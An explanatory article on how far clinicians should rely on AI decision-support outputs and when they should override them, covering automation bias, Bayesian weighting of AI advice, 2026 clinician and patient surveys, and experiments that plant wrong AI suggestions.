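# How far clinicians should rely on AI outputs, and when they should override them

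## What does it mean to rely on an AI output or to override it?

Clinical decision support is software that informs a clinician's decision about a patient but does not make it. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as warnings when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact badly. Much of the newer software uses artificial intelligence (AI) models built from large numbers of past scans, records or texts. An AI output is the score, label, alert, diagnosis or recommendation that such a system gives the clinician. Clinicians rely on an output to the extent that their final decision, meaning what they do for the patient, follows it. They override it when they act against it or set it aside.

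Reliance in this sense is a behaviour. A doctor who says she distrusts AI but follows its recommendations every time relies on it heavily. But agreement alone does not show reliance, since she might have made the same decision without the AI.

A 61-year-old man has a chest CT scan because of a cough that has lasted two months. An image-reading program marks a small spot in his right lung as probable cancer. His doctor could act on the output alone and book a needle biopsy of the lung. She could also weigh the output together with other evidence. For example, she might ask about past infections and find a four-year-old scan from another hospital that shows the same spot at the same size. That would suggest an old scar, since most lung cancers would have grown. Or she could set the output aside without looking further, perhaps because the program has marked a dozen harmless spots that week.

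Integration here means weighing the output together with other information, which can lead a clinician to follow the output or override it. The old scan is a reason to override. If it had shown clear lungs, the same careful doctor would have booked the biopsy. An override can therefore be thoughtful or careless, and no one can tell which from the final decision alone.

A clinician can also decline to decide whether to accept or override an AI output. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a test platform on which simulated psychologists respond to AI diagnoses, lets them accept, override or defer. More generally, deferral is a rule by which the AI or the clinician hands a case to the other, as when a program leaves a blurred scan unlabelled for the radiologist to read.

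### The four possible results

A biopsy or a few years of follow-up will usually show whether the program's label was correct. The doctor may have accepted or overridden either a correct label or an incorrect one, so there are four possible results.

| | The spot is cancer (label correct) | The spot is a scar (label incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor follows the label** | Right acceptance: the biopsy finds the cancer early | Wrong acceptance: the man has a needless biopsy |
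| **Doctor overrides the label** | Wrong override: the cancer grows untreated | Right override: the man avoids a needless biopsy |

Always following a program's outputs avoids wrong overrides but allows wrong acceptances, and always overriding them does the reverse. Suppose a program produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are correct. A doctor who follows all of them wrongly accepts 50. Her colleague overrides 100, 40 of them correctly. He wrongly accepts only 10 outputs but wrongly overrides 60, so he makes 70 errors, compared with her 50. Overriding reduces the total number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right.

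Counting errors is a crude measure of harm, though. If missing a cancer does ten times as much harm as a needless biopsy, a doctor who overrides an AI's cancer labels must be right in more than ten of every eleven cases to do more good than harm.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output and discount evidence against it, which leads clinicians to accept incorrect outputs. A brief from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) links it particularly to time pressure and high workload. According to the brief, hospitals often bring in AI to lighten clinicians' mental load, but clinicians may get that relief by checking the outputs less carefully. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement, which leads clinicians to override correct outputs.

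A single error does not prove that a clinician is biased. A doctor might accept a wrong AI label without bias, having checked everything available and found that the scan, the history and the blood tests all supported it. To detect bias and measure how often clinicians accept wrong advice, experimenters deliberately mix wrong outputs with right ones and compare the resulting decisions with those of clinicians who saw no output.

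AHRQ describes two other habits of mind that can produce the same errors. Because of confirmation bias, a clinician may scrutinize an output less when it matches their first impression than when it contradicts it. Because of functional fixedness, a clinician who has seen a plausible diagnosis on the screen finds it harder to think of a rarer one.

### Errors of commission and errors of omission

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, like the needless biopsy. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. If the program leaves a real tumour unmarked and the radiologist moves on to the next patient, she has also followed an incorrect output, even though no instruction appeared on the screen.

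AHRQ uses the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable. A model that rarely errs gives clinicians little practice in catching errors, so they become less vigilant and miss the few that do occur. On this account, a better model makes fewer mistakes, but each one can be harder to catch.

Omissions can happen even when the program works as intended. Software for finding lung nodules does not mark broken ribs, so a radiologist who stops looking once she has checked the marked spots may miss a fracture even though no output was incorrect. Omissions are also harder to count. A hospital can log every alert a clinician dismisses, but a tumour that both the program and the radiologist missed leaves no entry in the log and may be found only when the patient returns with symptoms.

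### Kinds of clinical AI

What counts as following or overriding an AI output depends on the kind of system. The simplest case is an alert. In KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026), Chris Harper, chief information officer of the University of Kansas Health System, described models that scan medical records and flag likely cases of sepsis, a fast-moving reaction to infection that can kill without immediate treatment. A nurse or doctor follows such an alert by acting on it and overrides it by dismissing it. The absence of an alert is also an output, and relying on it can lead clinicians to miss a case the system didn't flag.

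When a model gives a patient a risk score, such as a 20% chance of developing sepsis, that patient's outcome can't prove the score right or wrong. The score is accurate if about 20 of every 100 patients who receive it develop sepsis. The four-way table applies only once somebody sets a threshold, such as treating everyone at 20% or above, which turns the score into advice. Clinicians can also override a graded output in either direction. In the scheme of Cenacchi and colleagues, a psychologist can raise an estimate of severity for the patient's safety or lower it to avoid a false alarm.

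AI tools that read images mark a region of a scan or attach a label to it. The clinician can at least check the output against the same scan, but she usually cannot inspect how the tool produced it. AHRQ describes this as a general problem for clinicians reviewing AI outputs, who have to watch for errors, often with little insight into how or why a model reached its conclusion.

A large language model (LLM), such as those behind ChatGPT, is trained on text and answers in free language. Doctors consult LLM advisers much as they would a reference book or a colleague. The best known in US medicine is OpenEvidence, a free tool. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites surveys suggesting that roughly half of physicians use it. In May the Los Angeles hospital Cedars-Sinai (2026) announced a version for its own clinicians that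 combines medical evidence with information from the patient's electronic record. An answer several paragraphs long may be right about the diagnosis and wrong about the dose, so a doctor may accept one part and override the other. The same is true of drafted notes and patient messages, which clinicians mostly edit. This partial reliance is much harder to record than a dismissed alert.

Some systems act without review, for example by adjusting a dose or sending out a normal scan report. Nobody is there to override them at the moment of decision, so clinicians can only monitor them, stop them or try to reverse what they did. Such systems fall outside clinical decision support as defined above. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) released a framework for "agentic" AI that takes on clinical functions. According to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*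 (2026), the framework lists questions about evidence, oversight and accountability but sets no requirements. California law now requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI.

### What a clinician may know that the system does not

An output can reflect only the data that went into it, which for an image reader may be a single scan. The program in the example had no information about the older scan at the other hospital, the tuberculosis the man had at twenty, or the weight loss he mentioned as he was leaving. A doctor may also know that the data are wrong, because someone mislabelled a blood sample or copied an old diagnosis from one note to the next.

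The gap is narrower for a tool with access to the patient's record, like the one at Cedars-Sinai. Clinicians may also miss information that software can process, such as ten years of laboratory results that no doctor has time to reread during a short visit. Because clinician and software draw on partly different information, the two together might decide better than either alone, which researchers call complementarity.

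The patient's wishes can change what the doctor should do, but not whether the spot is cancer. Suppose the label is correct and the program also recommends a biopsy, but the man has advanced heart failure and does not want one. A doctor who respects his choice accepts the label and overrides the recommendation. That override is not wrong, but a study that scored final decisions against the diagnosis alone would count it as wrong.

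Some health systems' policies require clinicians to integrate AI outputs with other information and their own judgement. *AI transparency*, a policy of the California health system Hoag, allows AI outputs only as support and requires clinicians to review the relevant information and use their professional judgement before deciding on a diagnosis or treatment. AHRQ is more doubtful about what happens in practice. It describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI-generated ones, and warns that this arrangement assumes reviewers are effective and consistent, which is not always true.

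### How widely clinicians use AI in late 2026

In November 2026, the West Health-Gallup Center on Healthcare in America released a survey of 1,007 US clinicians. HealthDay (2026) reported that 89% had used AI for work in the past year, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points, but only 20% had received any formal training in it. Primary care doctors used it mostly to gather information about medications (78%) or symptoms and conditions (76%), but 53% had also used it to review a patient's test results or imaging.

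An AMA survey of nearly 1,700 physicians, published in March, found similar overall use but much less use for diagnosis. In total, 81% used AI professionally, more than double the 2023 level (O'Reilly, 2026, *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*). The most common purpose was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, and only 17% used AI for assistive diagnosis. Some of the gap between 17% and 53% probably comes from the questions, since having used AI to go over a test result is a looser standard than using it to help diagnose. The 53% figure also covers only primary care doctors, and the two surveys were eight months apart, during a period of rapid adoption.

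By November more than half of physicians were using AI daily, according to a survey by Doximity, an online network for physicians that also offers AI tools. Vaidya (2026), in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, reported that use was spreading from administrative tasks to clinical ones, while physicians remained worried about accuracy. All of these figures measure use rather than reliance. They count a doctor who consults a tool every day but ignores half of its answers the same way as one who follows every answer.

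### What patients want

In the West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 US adults, 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions as long as their doctor could change or override them. With no review by a doctor, the share fell to 9%. Gallup also asked about two specific tasks, and HealthDay gives the share of adults who were comfortable with each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Reviewing medical images | Decisions about medication |
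|---|---|---|
| AI decides and a doctor can override | 53% | 49% |
| A doctor decides with some help from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI decides with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Respondents made little distinction between a doctor who decides with AI help and an AI decision that a doctor can overrule. For images, the difference was within the survey's 1.7-point margin of error. They cared whether a doctor was involved at all. But the two arrangements protect a patient equally well only if doctors step in when the output is wrong.

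While 56% of patients said they would be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could override, 36% of clinicians thought that most of their patients would be. HealthDay presents this as a 20-point gap and as a sign that patients are more comfortable with AI than doctors are. That comparison is shaky because the 36% reflects clinicians' guesses about their patients' comfort, not the clinicians' own.

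Other polls find more unease. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults and found 60% uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, against 30% comfortable. But Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) also gives figures for specific tasks that are much closer to Gallup's. For diagnosis, 47% were open to AI if a human did a final review, 3% were open to AI alone and 41% were not open to it. For analysing scans, 60% were open to AI with a final human review. The wording of the question seems to account for much of the difference between polls, since support is far higher when the question specifies a human check. Medical Economics (2026) reported that nearly half of respondents to an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey were uncomfortable with a doctor using AI in place of independent clinical judgement.

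Patients also want to know when AI is involved. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 81% said that a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans or makes a diagnosis, and 63% wanted more say over its use. Only 16% said that a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 89% of clinicians who use AI at work, even if many use it only for paperwork or background reading. Many patients have probably had an AI output play some part in their care without knowing it, so they could not ask whether their doctor agreed with it.

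## How should an AI output be weighed against other information about the patient?

Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives an exact answer in principle. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1 to 1. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

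The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the share of patients with the disease who show the evidence, divided by the share of patients without the disease who show it.

Suppose the man with the spot on his lung has a 10% prior probability of cancer, because 10% of men with his age, symptoms and kind of spot have it. Suppose also that the image-reading program has a sensitivity of 90%, so it marks 90% of cancers, and a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly marks 10% of harmless spots. A mark then has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9. The prior probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 9 gives even odds. If the program marks his spot, the man therefore has a 50% chance of cancer.

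Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 such men, 100 have cancer, and the program marks 90 of them. It also marks 90 of the 900 men without cancer. Harmless spots are so much more common than cancerous ones that only half of the 180 marked men have cancer, even though the program classifies 90% of all spots correctly. If the program leaves a spot unmarked, the chance of cancer falls to about 1.2%.

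The doctor then weighs the man and finds that he has lost six kilograms. If such weight loss is three times as common in men with cancer as in men without it, its likelihood ratio is 3, and the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The order of the two findings makes no difference. If she had weighed him first, the probability would have risen from 10% to 25%, and then to 75% with the program's output.

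An AI output therefore has no fixed weight. If a man's prior probability were 1%, the same mark on his scan would raise it to only about 8%. Doctors already interpret laboratory tests this way. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* gives the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. The same value means something different in a young person with atypical chest pain than in an older person with septic shock.

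### When the AI has already used the evidence

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that among patients with the disease, and also among those without it, one piece does not make the other more likely. Suppose the program reads the patient's record as well as his scan, and its label already takes full account of the weight loss. The probability then stays at 50%, and a doctor who multiplies the odds by 3 for the weight loss and arrives at 75% has counted the same evidence twice. Often the overlap is only partial, and the right answer then usually lies between the two figures.

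Treating the AI's output as independent of the doctor's judgment when it isn't can cause a large error. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If both have looked at the same X-ray and any shadow that misleads one also misleads the other, the probability stays close to 6.5% after the second flag.

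Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's information that the clinician already has. In their mathematical model, seeing the AI output never makes decisions worse for a clinician who allows for the overlap, but it can for one who treats the output as independent. The second clinician still benefits when overlap is small. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes that clinician's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. When overlap is large, it is always better to let either the clinician or the AI decide alone. The model also implies that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI gets better at using the same sources, but can change when the AI gains new ones. Connecting an AI to the patient's record, as Cedars-Sinai has done, may therefore improve its answers but also make them harder to combine with the doctor's own view, because both would draw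 on the same notes.

A clinician's opinion can also influence the AI's output. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of ways for clinicians and an AI to work together on diagnoses, checked for this in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it gave its opinion first. Agreement is therefore weak confirmation when the AI has already seen the clinician's diagnoses. Yet in another study, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, clinicians often became more confident when AI information matched a plan they already had. That added confidence is reasonable only to the extent that the AI based its answer on something they had not already considered.

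Clinicians often have information that an AI lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a simple risk score with nine inputs. At most score values, physicians' decisions to admit or discharge patients with the same score still helped to predict who would suffer a serious complication. The physicians must have noticed something that the score did not capture. Overall, though, the physicians and the score performed about equally well. Physicians might also have less to add to a model that could read their notes.

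Accuracy alone is therefore an incomplete guide to choosing an AI tool. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead measure how much an ideal decision-maker could gain by adding the AI's information to what people's decisions already reflect. In their online experiment with members of the public, the AI model that offered more of this additional information improved people's decisions more.

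### Why published accuracy may not apply to this patient

The calculation for the lung spot used a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, which a developer would have measured in some group of patients. Specificity can be much lower in other groups. If the man lives where tuberculosis is common, many of his neighbours will have old scars that look like tumours, and the program might wrongly mark 30% of harmless spots instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio of a mark then falls from 9 to 3, and the man's chance of cancer is 25% instead of 50%.

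Sensitivity depends on how advanced the disease is. A program tested mostly on large tumours may find 90% of those but only 60% of small ones. For a patient whose cancer, if present, would be at an early stage, the chance of cancer after an unmarked scan is then 4.7%, almost four times the 1.2% that the published figures imply.

Missing data can also make an AI output less reliable. Suppose a sepsis model uses lactate, a blood measurement that often rises in severe infection, but nobody has ordered the test. Some models fill in a typical value, so a low score may partly reflect the missing test. A clinician who notices this has good reason to give the score less weight and order the test.

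A model's risk score usually has a prior built into it. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50% chance of sepsis, and 20% of the patients in its training data had sepsis. The patient's features raised the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a likelihood ratio of 4. On a ward where only 5% of patients develop sepsis, the same features imply a probability of about 17%. Using the 50% figure there would overstate the risk, and combining it with another prior would count the base rate twice. Developers can recalibrate a model for each hospital, but a clinician looking at a score can rarely tell whether they have.

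### From a probability to a decision

What to do about a given probability depends on the harm of each possible mistake. A doctor should act when the probability exceeds a treatment threshold, which in the simplest case is:

threshold = harm of acting needlessly ÷ (harm of acting needlessly + harm of failing to act)

If missing a cancer is ten times as harmful as a needless biopsy, the threshold for recommending a biopsy is a 1 in 11 chance of cancer, or about 9%. A 50% chance is far above that, so the doctor should recommend a biopsy.

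The threshold depends on how the patient weighs the harms. Suppose the man's heart failure makes a biopsy dangerous for him and limits what he would gain from treatment, so he regards a needless biopsy as twice as bad as leaving a cancer untreated. His threshold is then 67%. He should decline a biopsy when the chance of cancer is 50% but accept one at 75%, so his decision depends on whether the doctor has counted the weight loss correctly. A program that recommends a biopsy uses a threshold that its developers chose without knowing him.

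The threshold also determines when an AI output is useful. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that an output has value only when it can change the treatment decision. With the 9% threshold and the program described above, it can do so when the prior probability of cancer is between about 1% and 47%. If the doctor puts the chance of cancer at 60% before seeing the output, an unmarked scan would lower it only to 14%, which is above the threshold, so she should still recommend the biopsy.

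### When overriding pays

Clinicians do not work through these calculations for every patient. A hospital could still ask whether, over many cases, its clinicians' overrides do more good than harm. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. In each case she has a chance of c × e of correcting an error and a chance of f × (1 − e) of introducing one. Overriding increases the number of correct decisions if

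c × e > f × (1 − e)

and the two sides are equal when e = f ÷ (c + f).

Consider a clinician who corrects 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly rejects only 5% of its correct outputs. Her break-even point is an AI error rate of 7.7%. In 1,000 cases, her overrides have the following effect:

| AI error rate | AI errors | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she rejects | Net change in correct decisions |
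|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 48 | 46 | +2 |
| 4% | 40 | 24 | 48 | −24 |

She is equally skilled in both rows, but the better AI leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to reject by mistake. To break even with it, she would have to reduce her wrong rejections from 5% to 2.5%. In practice, her skill may change. If she becomes less vigilant as the AI improves, as AHRQ warns, c falls and her overrides do even less good. If she learns to override only when she has strong evidence, f falls and her overrides may still help.

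The formula so far treats all errors alike. Let r be the harm of a wrong override divided by the harm of a wrong acceptance. Break-even then comes at e = f × r ÷ (c + f × r), and the AI's positive and negative outputs need separate calculations. Suppose again that a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a needless biopsy:

- If the clinician wrongly overrides a cancer label, she misses a cancer, so r is 10. Her overrides do more good than harm only if more than 45% of the labels are wrong.
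- If she wrongly overrides an all-clear, she causes a needless biopsy, so r is 0.1. Her overrides pay if more than 0.8% of the all-clears are wrong.

In the lung example, 50% of the cancer labels and 1.2% of the all-clears are wrong. A clinician with these values of c and f would do some good by overriding either kind, although the margin is narrow for the cancer labels.

Hospitals seldom know c and f. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans in a hospital system that was introducing an AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists disagreed with the AI in 16% of the cases where it flagged a clot and in 3% of those where it did not. These figures count right and wrong overrides together. To separate them, researchers need a reliable diagnosis for every patient, including those on whom the radiologist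 and the AI agreed.

### How radiologists combine an AI output with their own reading

The most detailed test of whether clinicians follow the Bayesian rule is an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2023). In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, drawn from a set of 324. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 X-rays, which uses only the image to estimate the probability of each of a range of conditions. Before starting, the radiologists learned how accurate the model was and that it used only the X-ray, and they looked at 50 examples of its output.

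Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the X-ray and the AI's probabilities, with the X-ray and the patient's clinical history, and with all three. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologist used a slider to rate its probability and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

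The researchers ran the experiment in three ways. In the largest group, 159 radiologists saw each patient only once. Another 33, at a Vietnamese hospital group, assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. From the last two groups, the researchers could see how the AI changed an individual radiologist's opinion of a given patient.

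Many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York. Accuracy here means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong. The main results held when the researchers defined the standard in other ways, for example by excluding cases on which the panel was unsure.

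The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and centre of the chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of its predictions and the radiologists' readings scored 0.88, so there was something to gain from using both.

On average, the radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history did help, bringing their probabilities 4.0% closer to the panel's verdict.

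The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but harmed those who were already confident, usually correctly, that a finding was absent. Someone who followed Bayes' theorem and understood the AI would not lose accuracy in any of these groups, because at worst they would learn nothing from the output.

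To find out what was going wrong, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They used the odds rule in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds with AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI output) + d × (log odds without AI)

If radiologists used the rule correctly, b and d would both equal 1. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so radiologists gave the AI far less weight than their own reading. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. In the lung example, a doctor using these weights would raise her estimate from 10% to only about 20% after a positive output, when she should raise it to 50%.

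Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why some readings got worse, because a radiologist who adjusts an estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up closer to the right answer. The second error was double counting. The radiologists and the AI had looked at the same X-ray, but the radiologists revised their probabilities as if the AI's evidence were independent of theirs.

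This can even lead a radiologist to raise her estimate when she should lower it. Suppose that 15% of patients have a cloudy area in the lung, and the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of one. Taken alone, that is a reason for more concern. But the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, and the AI usually gives about 60% for X-rays with a shadow like this. Its 30% is a sign that this shadow is less worrying than most, so she should lower her estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, although the ideal calculation would have lowered them.

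In 22.5% of the assessments, treating the AI's output as independent evidence would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and in these cases seeing the output made radiologists less accurate. A model with both errors also fitted the data significantly better than models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of accuracy with and without the AI.

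The lung example shows how both errors can occur. If the program's label is entirely new information, a doctor who raises her estimate from 10% to 20% has raised it too little. If the label only repeats what she has already seen on the scan, she should have stayed at 10%. She needs to know how much of the output is new, and she cannot tell that from a probability on a screen.

Radiologists also differed, and 48% of them did improve with the AI. The experiment tested one model from 2019 that produced probabilities for particular findings. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to generative AI, which can give reasons that a doctor may be able to compare with her own.

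### Newer tests

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data from all 227 radiologists using 15 findings instead of two. Average accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Less accurate radiologists gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their performance also gained more. This link with confidence fits the Bayesian account, since people need to know how good their own judgement is to weigh an AI output against it correctly. However, the link was not statistically significant in several of Martin's alternative analyses, and it does not prove that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy would help.

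A separate experiment tested whether people weigh an AI better when they know how accurate it is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents, who were not clinicians, to estimate from photographs the probability that someone was over 21. Each participant made 160 estimates, and after each one saw an AI recommendation and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time and the participants' first answers 61% of the time. About half of the participants learned how the AI had been trained and how often it was right for each age group.

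Participants again gave the AI too little weight, and the accuracy figures made almost no difference. An "over 21" recommendation had a likelihood ratio of 2.75, so an undecided participant should have moved from 50% to about 73% if the AI's evidence was independent of their own. Across all rounds, participants moved towards the recommendation by an average of only 7 percentage points. They revised their answers most when the AI contradicted a judgement they had been nearly certain of, although Bayes' theorem calls for only a small change in probability in that case. Kovach and colleagues found signs of the same pattern when they re-examined the radiologists' data.

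The accuracy figures may have had so little effect partly because participants had already guessed the AI's accuracy fairly well. An overall figure also leaves out much of the information needed to apply the Bayesian rule. Kovach and colleagues suggest that people may need to know how reliable the AI is in cases like the one they are assessing, and how much its evidence overlaps with their own.

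## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight on average, but even clinicians who do this can adopt a wrong output in a particular case. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's output show how often clinicians adopt them.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on LLMs in infectious disease medicine, reports that autopilots did not end plane crashes, partly because imperfect automation made people complacent and worsened their decisions. Skitka and colleagues argued that people who receive automated cues put less effort into looking for other information.

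In 2012 Goddard and colleagues reviewed the evidence from medicine and proposed a strict measure of automation bias. It counts only the cases in which a clinician gives the right answer without advice, then switches to a wrong one after receiving wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found such switches in 6% to 11% of cases. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26% more likely.

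### Experiments with planted errors

Part of the effect may not be specific to AI. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians wrong advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects diagnosis, takes this as a sign that clinicians defer to advice in general when they are unsure.

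In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists gave the correct rating in these shares of cases:

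| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The comparison probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it measures them against correct ones, which may have helped some radiologists reach a rating they would have missed alone. Part of the drop would then come from losing that help.

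Clinicians can also be misled when AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors in the test set.

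The best test of how physicians respond to wrong advice from an LLM is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, alongside their usual reference sources. Half of the physicians could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six.

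Participants could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group a participant was in scored each answer's list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

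These averages understate the effect of a single error, because both groups received sound advice in three of the six cases. If the groups performed equally on those three, the errors lowered performance by about 28 points in each of the other cases. The averages also include physicians who never opened the advice, which dilutes the effect further.

Like the mammography experiment, the trial had no group that worked without AI. It also had no untrained group, so, as Sánchez points out, it shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune to wrong AI advice, but not whether the training helped. Some of the same researchers have since tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026).

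### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors in these experiments could detect an error only from their own medical knowledge. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, instead showed doctors the results of their decisions, and those results contradicted the AI. The researchers recruited 223 physicians online, and each decided whether to give an unproven drug to each of 60 imaginary patients with a made-up disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as weakly sensitive. After each decision, the physician immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

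The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated how well the drug worked for each kind of patient, from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

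| Experiment and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "weakly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "weakly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, withholding it cut a patient's chance of recovery by 50 percentage points. The average physician treated about ten fewer patients with the "weakly sensitive" label than with the other label, which implies about five fewer recoveries among 30 people.

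It is less clear that the physicians in the first experiment reasoned badly. An average participant treated about 17 "weakly sensitive" patients and saw about 12 recover. With so few patients, that result is compatible with a true recovery rate from about 47% to 87%. A physician who assumed that someone had validated the labels therefore had only weak evidence against them. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible, since nobody had prior knowledge of the disease and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. But they argue that the physicians' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries they saw.

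That reply is stronger for the second experiment, where the average physician left about 19 "weakly sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them get better anyway. Yet the physicians rated the useless drug at almost 50 even for this group. Some of that error would probably occur without AI, because people tend to credit a treatment when many patients take it and many recover. The researchers chose a high recovery rate because it encourages this illusion.

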